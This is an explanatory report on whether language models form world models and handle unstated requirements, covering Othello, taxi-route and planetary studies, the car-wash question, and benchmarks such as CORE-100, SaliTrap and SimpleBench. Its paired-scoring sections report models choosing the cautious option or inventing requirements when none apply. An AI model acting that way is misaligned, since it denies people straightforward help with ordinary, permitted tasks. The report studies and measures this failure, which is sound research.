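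This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce a representation of a hidden state, and that the network uses it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports up to 99% accuracy with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. The network's method for working out the board is less impressive. Mitchell describes work from 2024 in which student researchers found that Othello-GPT relies on many small rules. One rule treats square B4 as empty if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves. Any single rule can be wrong, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares this with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well without the right mechanism, and doubts that the rules would carry over to a ten-by-ten board.

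The second artificial world tests Bender and Koller's argument more directly, since they had also argued that a model trained on program code alone could not learn what the code does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. They put five pairs of grids in front of each program, written out as tokens, with each pair showing a grid before and after the program ran. They then trained a model to predict this text. When the model was given five new pairs and had to write a program that fitted them, it was correct 92.4% of the time.

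The training text never included the grids between one instruction and the next. Yet probes could read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The strongest probe scored 82.3% overall, and a linear one scored 63.2%. To find out how much of this result came from the probes rather than the model, the two researchers trained new probes to read the instructions under changed meanings. The new probes did worse, though they should have done as well if the model had stored only the text. There was also slight evidence that the model represented steps it had not yet written. Two steps ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for simply assuming that nothing would change.

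Bender and Koller have a partial answer here, because their thought experiment left out sample inputs and outputs, and Jin and Rinard included them. These grids connect the code to what it does, even though the model receives them as text. But the web is full of programs printed next to their output, and recipes next to descriptions of the dish, so Jin and Rinard's experiment is arguably closer to real training data than the thought experiment was.

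The evidence is thinner for full-sized language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran names through Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the internal activity at the last token of each name. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from this activity for places, and dates for names tied to a time. The place names covered the world, the United States and New York City. The probes worked, and Gurnee and Tegmark wrote of "literal world models". Marcus, in *Muddles about Models*, largely accepted the result but rejected the conclusion, because activity that correlates with location need not be a causal model of anything. He is right on Andreas's scale, since the probes found something like a map. Texts that mention Lyon tend to mention Grenoble too, which alone could place the two names close together.

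### How a model can predict well with a wrong map

A program can predict almost perfectly without representing anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the whole grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end. Its errors all come after a column has filled, when choosing a legal move reliably requires knowing which columns are full.

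Two situations can allow the same next step and differ only much later, so checking single steps can miss a badly wrong model. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Write $L(s)$ for the set of continuations that a model accepts after a sequence $s$, and $q(s)$ for the true state that the sequence leads to. A model with the right states should satisfy

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \iff L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

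In words, two routes to the same corner should leave the same onward routes open, and routes to different corners should not.

They applied this to Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between points and another on random walks through the streets, giving each route only as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west. Both models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first usually found the true shortest route. But both did poorly at recognising that two routes had reached the same place, scoring 0.10 and 0.50, where a perfect map scores 1. A street map reconstructed from the second model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the team added random errors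 to correct routes at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The study was often cited as evidence that language models have no coherent picture of the world. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas have since shown in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that this conclusion was wrong for the random-walk model. From the model's internals, they read the taxi's current intersection with high accuracy almost everywhere and recovered most of the streets. They could also "teleport" the taxi by replacing the signal for its current intersection with the signal for one next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new position.

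The model failed because it lost track of the taxi's position, even though its map was good. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their signals overlap. The signal for the true position weakens when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, and the signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger. Training hardly ever included this situation. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Errors that cluster in such rides may also be why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than one with the same number of errors scattered at random.

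The model trained on shortest routes really does have a poor map:

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours (Vafa and colleagues) | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of a forced detour at each turn (Vafa and colleagues) | 6% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance of a forced detour at each turn (Vafa and colleagues) | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections readable inside the network with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
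| Street connections readable inside the network (Beckmann and colleagues) | 23.5% | 89.2% |

(A forced detour here replaces the model's choice with the legal turn it rated least likely.)

The two models look equally good until detours are introduced, and the difference then comes from what their training data covered. Sensible drivers rarely turn away from their destination, so a model trained only on sensible routes gets little information about the other streets. Othello gave the same result. The model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Human writing resembles the championship games and the shortest routes because people write for a purpose and skip what doesn't serve it. This is a reason to expect patchy world models from text even if the training method can produce good ones. Network design also matters,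 and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the taxi task from making the network deeper.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues found a different gap, between predicting a motion and representing what causes it. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted new paths very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on the related task of predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should tend towards his law, in which the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The transformer's predicted forces instead fitted a nonsensical law.

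A model can predict a planet's path accurately without representing the force behind it. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a curve fitted to past positions gives the next position without any reference to mass. But the curve can't predict how the orbit would change if the Sun became heavier. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates how assumptions built into a network guide the kind of model it learns, reports that more data of the same kind did not solve this problem, and the forces failed to emerge even with datasets of 20 billion tokens. Neither result measures what a general-purpose LLM of 2026 can do with orbits. Such a model has been trained on thousands of statements of Newton's law and can write a program that applies it.

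### Whether errors compound over a long answer

LeCun has a further argument, which would apply even to a model with a good map. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token might take it out of the set of correct answers. In slides that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, he puts the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct at

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

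where $e$ is the chance of a fatal error at each token. With $e$ at 1%, 37% of 100-step answers are free of error, and about 4 in 100,000 of 1,000-step answers. Better training can lower $e$, but on this formula a long enough answer will always fail.

The slides state one assumption, that errors are independent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out a second, that the model can never recover from an error. He accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people use.

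Suppose the model corrects nine out of ten of its errors later in the same answer. The effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and 90% of 100-step answers come out right. Outside checks help even more. If the 100 steps are split into ten blocks of ten, the model gets each block right 90.4% of the time. If a reliable checker tests each block and allows up to three tries, the chance that all three fail is about 0.09%, and the whole answer is right 99% of the time. The retries add only about a tenth to the model's work.

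The formula doesn't apply to the Riemann proof of November 2026, which Williams reported, because Lean lets a computer check every line, and whoever is writing the proof can repair a line that fails. With an error rate of one in a million lines, the formula would give the proof's 17 million lines about one chance in 24 million of being correct.

All of these gains depend on how reliable the checker is and what kind of errors the model makes. If the checker misses one bad block in five, the 99% falls to about 81%. If the model makes the same mistake on every try, as it tends to when common wording outweighs the evidence, further tries won't help much. Errors can also make later errors more likely. After most slips, the taxi model found its place again from its memory of recent positions, but long rides far from the destination made slips more frequent. Compounding is therefore a real risk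 for long tasks that nobody can check along the way, but it doesn't mean that long outputs must fail.

### Language models as a restricted kind of world model

Some of the disagreement disappears under a formal definition. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper, defines a world model by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting distribution and a transition function

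$$T : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(S)$$

which gives the probabilities of the next state after each action. An LLM fits the definition if the state is the text so far, the only action is to choose a token, and the transition adds that token to the end. World models are then the broader class, and LLMs are members with tight restrictions. They represent states only as tokens, act one token at a time, rebuild the state from the text at each pass, learn from raw text without labelled actions, and use a network designed for discrete symbols.

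This is correct but settles very little, because adding a token to a text is a trivial transition. A model that produced random letters would fit the definition just as well. Dubois relies on the experiments with Othello, chess and place names to support the claim that LLMs represent anything outside the text. He replies to LeCun that tokens are only the interface and that the world model is in the network's internal activity. The Othello results support this reply, but only for Othello.

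LeCun favours systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen after an action. The more useful part of the paper describes a series of training methods between today's LLMs and those systems. A network can learn from ordinary text to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state. Only the last step, to LeCun's systems, needs records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. Dubois estimates that about $10^9$ such samples exist, compared with $10^{13}$ tokens of text. He agrees with LeCun that current LLMs cannot plan through a model of actions and their consequences, but expects developers to achieve this gradually. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that LLMs can acquire implicit knowledge of the world from text, and that explicit training on records of interaction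 improves their predictions of what an action will do.

### What the dispute means for reliability

The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a model of the thing described, but not that an LLM has a good model of hospitals, contracts or a particular person's inbox. Researchers have been able to check a network's internal model against the truth mostly in small, closed worlds with fixed rules, and even there the model's quality depended heavily on the training data.

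A good world model does not guarantee reliable answers either. The random-walk taxi model had an accurate map and still went wrong in unfamiliar conditions, while the shortest-route model had a poor map and was right 99% of the time until something forced it off its route. A test drawn from routine cases would have rated the two models equal. A company that wants to use an LLM therefore needs to know how often the job involves unusual cases and whether anyone has tested the model on them. Knowing whether the LLM "really" has a world model is of little use to the company.

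The check that Vafa and colleagues used on routes also works on ordinary questions. An evaluator describes one situation in two ways and sees whether the model gives the same answer, then changes the one detail that should matter and sees whether the answer changes. Vafa and colleagues tried a version on logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole seating, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 at recognising when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its score is weak evidence about its successors. The method is still useful because it needs no access to a model's internals, and anyone who knows which descriptions are equivalent can apply it. Any careful adult can judge that for seating puzzles, but drug doses or contract clauses require someone who knows the field.

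## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement

The seating puzzles contained every clue needed to solve them, but everyday questions often have an unstated requirement, a condition that decides the answer but goes unmentioned because the person asking takes it for granted. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked there whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that he put the question to ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and that all four told him to walk. He should drive, because the unstated requirement is that the car has to be at the car wash.

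Within days, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, tested 53 of them on the question. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 models chose to drive when asked once. When each model was asked ten times, 33 never chose to drive and only five always did: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Opper also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and 71.5% said drive.

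Opper sells tools for giving models more context, the remedy its post recommends, so the company had an interest in a striking result, though it published the data from every run. The human figure is low for such a plain fact, perhaps because some people pressed one of the two buttons without much thought.

The ten-run results also show that asking repeatedly helps little. The models answered correctly in 106 of 530 tries, or 20%. Taking the majority of each model's ten answers would have given nine models the right answer and left one tied, compared with 11 that were right on a single try.

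Some of the right answers had bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might need the car, then recommended walking anyway.

Researchers quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* gave the failures less weight. Chris Hay said the failing models were typically small or had their "thinking" turned off. Opper's data partly support him, since Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. Marina Danilevsky said the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned the answer from the web. If she is right, a model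 that answers it correctly today may still miss other unstated requirements, and new questions are needed to test for that.

### How distance competes with the requirement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a short distance pulls models towards walking. They used seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly: five from Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Instead of letting a model write an answer, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

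$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking (a positive score) in all six wordings of the question. The team also asked about filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre. Across the three questions, those six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right.

The team then varied the distance $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where the right answer really does depend on distance. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, a model would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, and its curve would stay flat. No model's curve did. The preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for coffee, and the requirement only lowered the curve:

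$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift $\delta$ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. It enters the same kind of sum as the evidence in the "chanted" example, which reduced the odds of the wrong word without reversing them.

Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored 8.4 for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for walking to a car wash at the same distance. The requirement lowered the score, but 4.9 still means odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The model still favoured walking to the car wash at 1 kilometre and did not switch to driving until the distance reached 2 kilometres.

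GPT-OSS-120B was the exception and favoured driving in all six wordings, although its curve still fell with distance. It got the answer right because it only slightly favoured walking for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a small shift towards driving was enough. The shift was smaller for the tyre shop, and the model favoured walking at 10 metres. In Opper's test, which asked the car-wash question differently, the same model chose driving in one of ten tries.

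The shift varied more than Li and colleagues suggest when they call it roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, it was −8.8 at 10 metres but averaged −4.9. The high correlations they report between the two curves (at least 0.80) are also partly expected, since any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The finding that no curve was flat is more secure. The method also made models answer immediately, so it shows their first inclination rather than the answer they would reach after reasoning.

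A requirement can shift a model's scores enough to produce the right answer every time, even if the scores still vary with another factor, such as price. In another test, the team varied the price difference between two businesses, the cheaper of which couldn't provide the service. Five of six models chose correctly at every price, though their scores still moved with the price.

### Which requirements models miss

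To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts and ran them on 14 models, ten times each. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting feature such as closeness, speed or low cost points to an option that an unstated requirement rules out. The models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average, but their accuracy depended on the type of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
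|---|---|---|
| The object must be there | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The method must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

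The car-wash type was the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91.1% of these questions right, but GPT-5.4 got 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to favour driving in the distance test, got 31.7%, so its success with the car wash was a poor predictor of its performance on similar questions.

Reporting bias may explain part of this, since people rarely write that a car must be at the car wash but often mention closing times and flat tyres. The test can't confirm this explanation, because every question about an object's presence also included closeness or speed as a misleading cue, and closeness was the most misleading cue of all. Stronger cues also lowered accuracy. In 19 scenarios that the team wrote in three versions, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

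### Paired scoring

A weakness of all these scores is that a model can get every question right by always recommending the more cautious option. If someone instead wants to buy a gift card from a car wash 50 metres away, they should walk. A model that has worked out why the car matters will change its answer, but one that has merely learned to answer "drive", perhaps from the viral question, will not. Tests that pose each question in isolation, as BrainBench does with its 100 brainteasers, can't distinguish between these two models.

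Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differ by a small edit that removes the requirement and reverses the right answer, such as asking about a lamp instead of a couch that is too heavy to carry. Five trained raters judged each question, and the team kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the answer to each question. In July 2026, ten models each answered every question seven times.

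The measure is called selectivity:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so after the edit removes the requirement. A perfect model scores $1 - 0 = 1$. A model that always chooses the cautious option scores $1 - 1 = 0$, although an ordinary test would give it full marks. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when it was needed and 31% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity is $0.92 - 0.31 = 0.61$.

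| | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, and the other nine models did worse. The human score is somewhat inflated because the team used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

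All ten models applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real one, which would put it first on an ordinary test, but it ranks fourth under paired scoring because in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious option both times. A right answer to a question like the car wash one is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed the requirement, since the model may choose the cautious option out of habit.

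The models also still missed requirements of the car-wash type, where an object has to be present. Together, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% or more on every other type. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they said drive only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem, but their results for individual models are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 questions of this type right in every run, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. Much of the shortfall came from Llama 4 Scout (28%), GPT-5.4 (47%) and GPT-OSS-120B (48%).

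Missing a requirement and inventing one are both directional errors, since either way the model recommends the opposite of the right action. Selectivity weights them equally, but one can do more harm than the other. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas buying a part that doesn't fit may waste a day. DeepSeek R1 missed 3.6% of requirements and invented them in 12.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed none and invented them in 18.4%. If situations with and without a requirement are equally common, DeepSeek R1 does less harm when both errors are equally harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 does less harm once a missed requirement is more than about 1.75 times as harmful as an invented one.

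Grading can go wrong in a similar way. Researchers often use a second model to grade answers and tell it what each question is testing. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to the edited questions with instructions that still described the original requirement, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response being graded, it graded every answer accurately.

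### Whether the model already has the missing fact

A model that answers "walk" may lack the knowledge that the car has to be at the car wash, or may have it and fail to use it. The simplest evidence on this comes from Jo, an independent developer who put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and got the answer "walk" every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. This was a leading question, but the model still needed the relevant knowledge to correct its answer.

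Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used an earlier set of paired questions to test whether two open models internally represent an unstated requirement. A linear probe on the models' internal activity detected whether a prompt contained such a requirement with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers took this as evidence that the models represent the requirement but fail to use it when deciding.

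They also tried to fix the problem by recording the activity at one layer while the model read a version of the question that stated the requirement, then inserting it while the model read the original. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the log-odds by 6.4 towards the right answer and had little effect on questions without a requirement. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect.

These results support the paper's title less well than Jo's follow-up question does. In the earlier set the team started from, questions with and without a requirement often differed by ten words or more, so a probe may have detected only the difference in wording. The inserted activity came from a prompt that stated the requirement, so the repair shows that Qwen3-14B can use the fact once someone supplies it, but not that the model had retrieved it from the original question.

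### Whether better prompts help

If models have the fact, a better prompt might get them to use it. Jo tried several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran each 20 times. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Telling it that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway raised its score from 0% to 30%. Asking it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised the score to 85%, and combining this with the details about the user raised it to 95%.

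Stating the task seems to have been the step that mattered. In all 17 successful runs with the four-step prompt alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" becomes a much more likely answer.

This depends on the model reasoning before it answers. In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The steps alone produced the right answer in all 100 runs. Jo then added them to the instructions of a real product, an interview coach whose prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer first.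 In one response, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by recommending that the user drive.

Both studies used a single question. The follow-up didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on it without the four steps, so it can't show how much they helped that model. Accuracy clearly fell with the long prompt, but the follow-up didn't test that prompt without the answer-first instructions, so the cause is only a plausible guess.

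Jo's studies also have no paired question, so they don't show whether the four steps would make the model recommend driving for a gift card as well. Li and colleagues tested this for three similar prompts, which asked four models to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, with a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was asked to break the goal into steps. The estimated change in selectivity was negative for six combinations.

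A fourth prompt included an instruction to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious option when it wasn't needed 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on the questions with a requirement hardly changed, so an ordinary test of accuracy on those questions would not have revealed the damage.

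In the earlier 500-prompt test, listing the necessary conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall share of prompts answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from questions without an unstated requirement. On the questions that contained one, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues' results are compatible with Jo's. Three of their four models already chose the cautious option more than 90% of the time when it was needed, which left little room for improvement, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on Jo's question. A prompt can fix a mistake that a model makes every time without improving its judgement across a range of everyday questions. Anyone who adopts such a prompt should test it within the full set of instructions and on questions where the requirement doesn't apply.

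Li, Krishnan and Padman found much greater harm from the same kinds of prompt. Four prompts widened the accuracy gap between questions with and without a requirement by more than 0.4 on average. Switching on extended thinking widened the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.28 to 0.85. Their questions were less closely matched. Another language model also graded the answers, so grading errors like those that Li and colleagues demonstrated may account for some of the effect. The smaller effects on the carefully matched pairs are more credible, though that test didn't vary how long the models could think.

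### Impossible tasks surrounded by numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used harder questions, in which no option works, in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling an electric car with petrol, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes an average of six numbers, giving prices, distances or times, that could lead the model to start calculating. To pass, the model must point out that the task is impossible and decline to plan it.

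Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5 and 8.8% for MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest. Models passed less often when a request contained more numbers. In 44.0% of cases, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem early but carried out the request anyway.

These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote each question to make a strong model fail, and kept only the questions it got wrong. The strong models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. Both models date from April 2026 and are the newest from their companies in any of these studies, so the results are also a poor guide to the models in use in December 2026.

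The team argues that models have the necessary common sense and that the numbers suppress it. To test this, they went back to cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied. When asked about the fact alone, without the request, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This supports the argument only for those cases, since the models had already shown that they knew something was wrong. The test leaves out the cases where a model never objected, which are the ones where it might lack the knowledge.

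Wu and colleagues also tried three short instructions on two models, and all three helped. The most effective was to check first whether the task was physically possible. But the reported gains are for impossible tasks, and a model could pass all of these by objecting to every request. The same instruction needs testing on similar requests that are possible.

### Stating the requirement

A more dependable remedy is to state the requirement in the question. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" to questions in CORE-100, all ten models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout improved from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch, made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information itself.

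Models can take a tempting shortcut even when the question states a requirement that rules it out. The 500 questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* state the deciding constraint, but at least one model failed 59% of the questions about functional or diagnostic tests and 55% of those about documents for rebates, warranties and refunds.

The remedy also depends on the user knowing the requirement, and for some everyday tasks most people don't. Li and colleagues dropped a candidate question that depended on a post office's rules for passport appointments, because the raters chose to walk there however the question was worded. They dropped another that depended on whether an urgent-care clinic could treat a fracture, since many clinics treat simple ones. CORE-100 therefore measures how well models handle requirements that ordinary adults recognise, not those that only someone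 in the field would know.

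## How reliable current models are on easy questions

Researchers have for years written tests of common sense that cover more than unstated requirements, and models have nearly solved most of the older ones. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. He reasoned that a machine would need to know something about trophies and suitcases to pass. By 2019, language models trained on similar sentences were right more than 90% of the time.

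In HellaSwag (2019), the test-taker picks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. PIQA (2020) contains practical questions, such as how best to cut a piece of glass. People scored about 95% on both. When the tests came out, the best models scored below 48% on HellaSwag and about 77% on PIQA. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag. In 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, replaced all six tests behind its ranking of open models because the best models were nearing human scores. Some models moved by as many as 59 places in the new ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

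These successes didn't settle whether models have common sense. Test questions and their answers spread across the web, and later models train on them. HellaSwag also uses wrong endings that software wrote and that were chosen because they fooled the models of the time, so a newer model might reject some of them on style alone. GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag three years before Opper found that most of 53 newer models recommended walking to the car wash.

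### Trick questions

SimpleBench is a harder test of the same kind, with 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording. Each question has six options, and the score is the average over five runs. The test's page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, gives a human baseline of 83.7%. By November 2026 the team had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in the title, which suggests that people no longer outperformed the best models on the test.

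| | Leaderboard date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | November 2025 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | November 2025 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The September scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit, which could not recheck the scores later. Guessing would score 16.7%, so GPT-4o did barely better than chance. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, worse than chance, which suggests that it tended to pick the planted wrong answers.

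The models' lead over people is too small to mean much. Nine people answered 25 questions each, and the margin of error on those 225 answers is about five points either way, before allowing for differences between the nine. The standard prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces, also includes the hint that the models "always pick the most realistic answer", which people asking for advice don't usually add. But the scores do show that the best models went from near chance to roughly the human average in about two years.

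*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) has five trick questions for each of 20 kinds of trap. One trap is recommending that someone use a broken thing to fix itself, as when a person whose internet is down asks whether to google the problem or phone the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best of the eight models tested, with 80.3% of its answers correct. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with thinking.

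The models averaged 40% on the two hardest types of question: the car-wash type, where an object has to be present, and questions that involve trying to see something from a place where it isn't visible. Tang concludes that even frontier models perform near chance on such questions, but two of the eight models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were already old by then. Both scored zero on the car-wash type, while the other six averaged about 53%, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking reached 73%.

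Longer reasoning raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points, with large differences between types:

| Type of question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a request or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Finding an answer stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| An object must be present | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| How far a key word applies | +13.3 | −20.0 |
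| Everyday physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang interprets the drops in score as a sign of overthinking, in which a model abandons a correct first answer. That may happen, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its results show 300 answers per model, or three per question. The score for each question type is therefore based on 15 answers, and a drop of 26.7 points means four fewer correct answers. Only the first two rows show the same clear effect in both models.

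BrainBench also has no formal human baseline. Tang designed the questions to be trivial for people but didn't test whether they are, and people do worse on such questions than authors expect (in Opper's survey, 28.5% chose to walk to the car wash). The missing baseline matters most for three questions that all eight models got wrong in every run. Testing these questions on people would show whether the models share a weakness or the answer key is disputable.

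### Right every time

Tang measured both a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74.3% on the first measure and 58.0% on the second. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published on 24 November 2026, uses this kind of consistency as its main measure.

Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts about models failing at elementary tasks. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts, grouped the prompts by the skill each one needed, and then wrote new questions so that no model could have seen the answers. Each new question had to test a single skill, and reviewers had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd.

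Finally, at least one of five models had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite). The team ran this filter in May and June 2026. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

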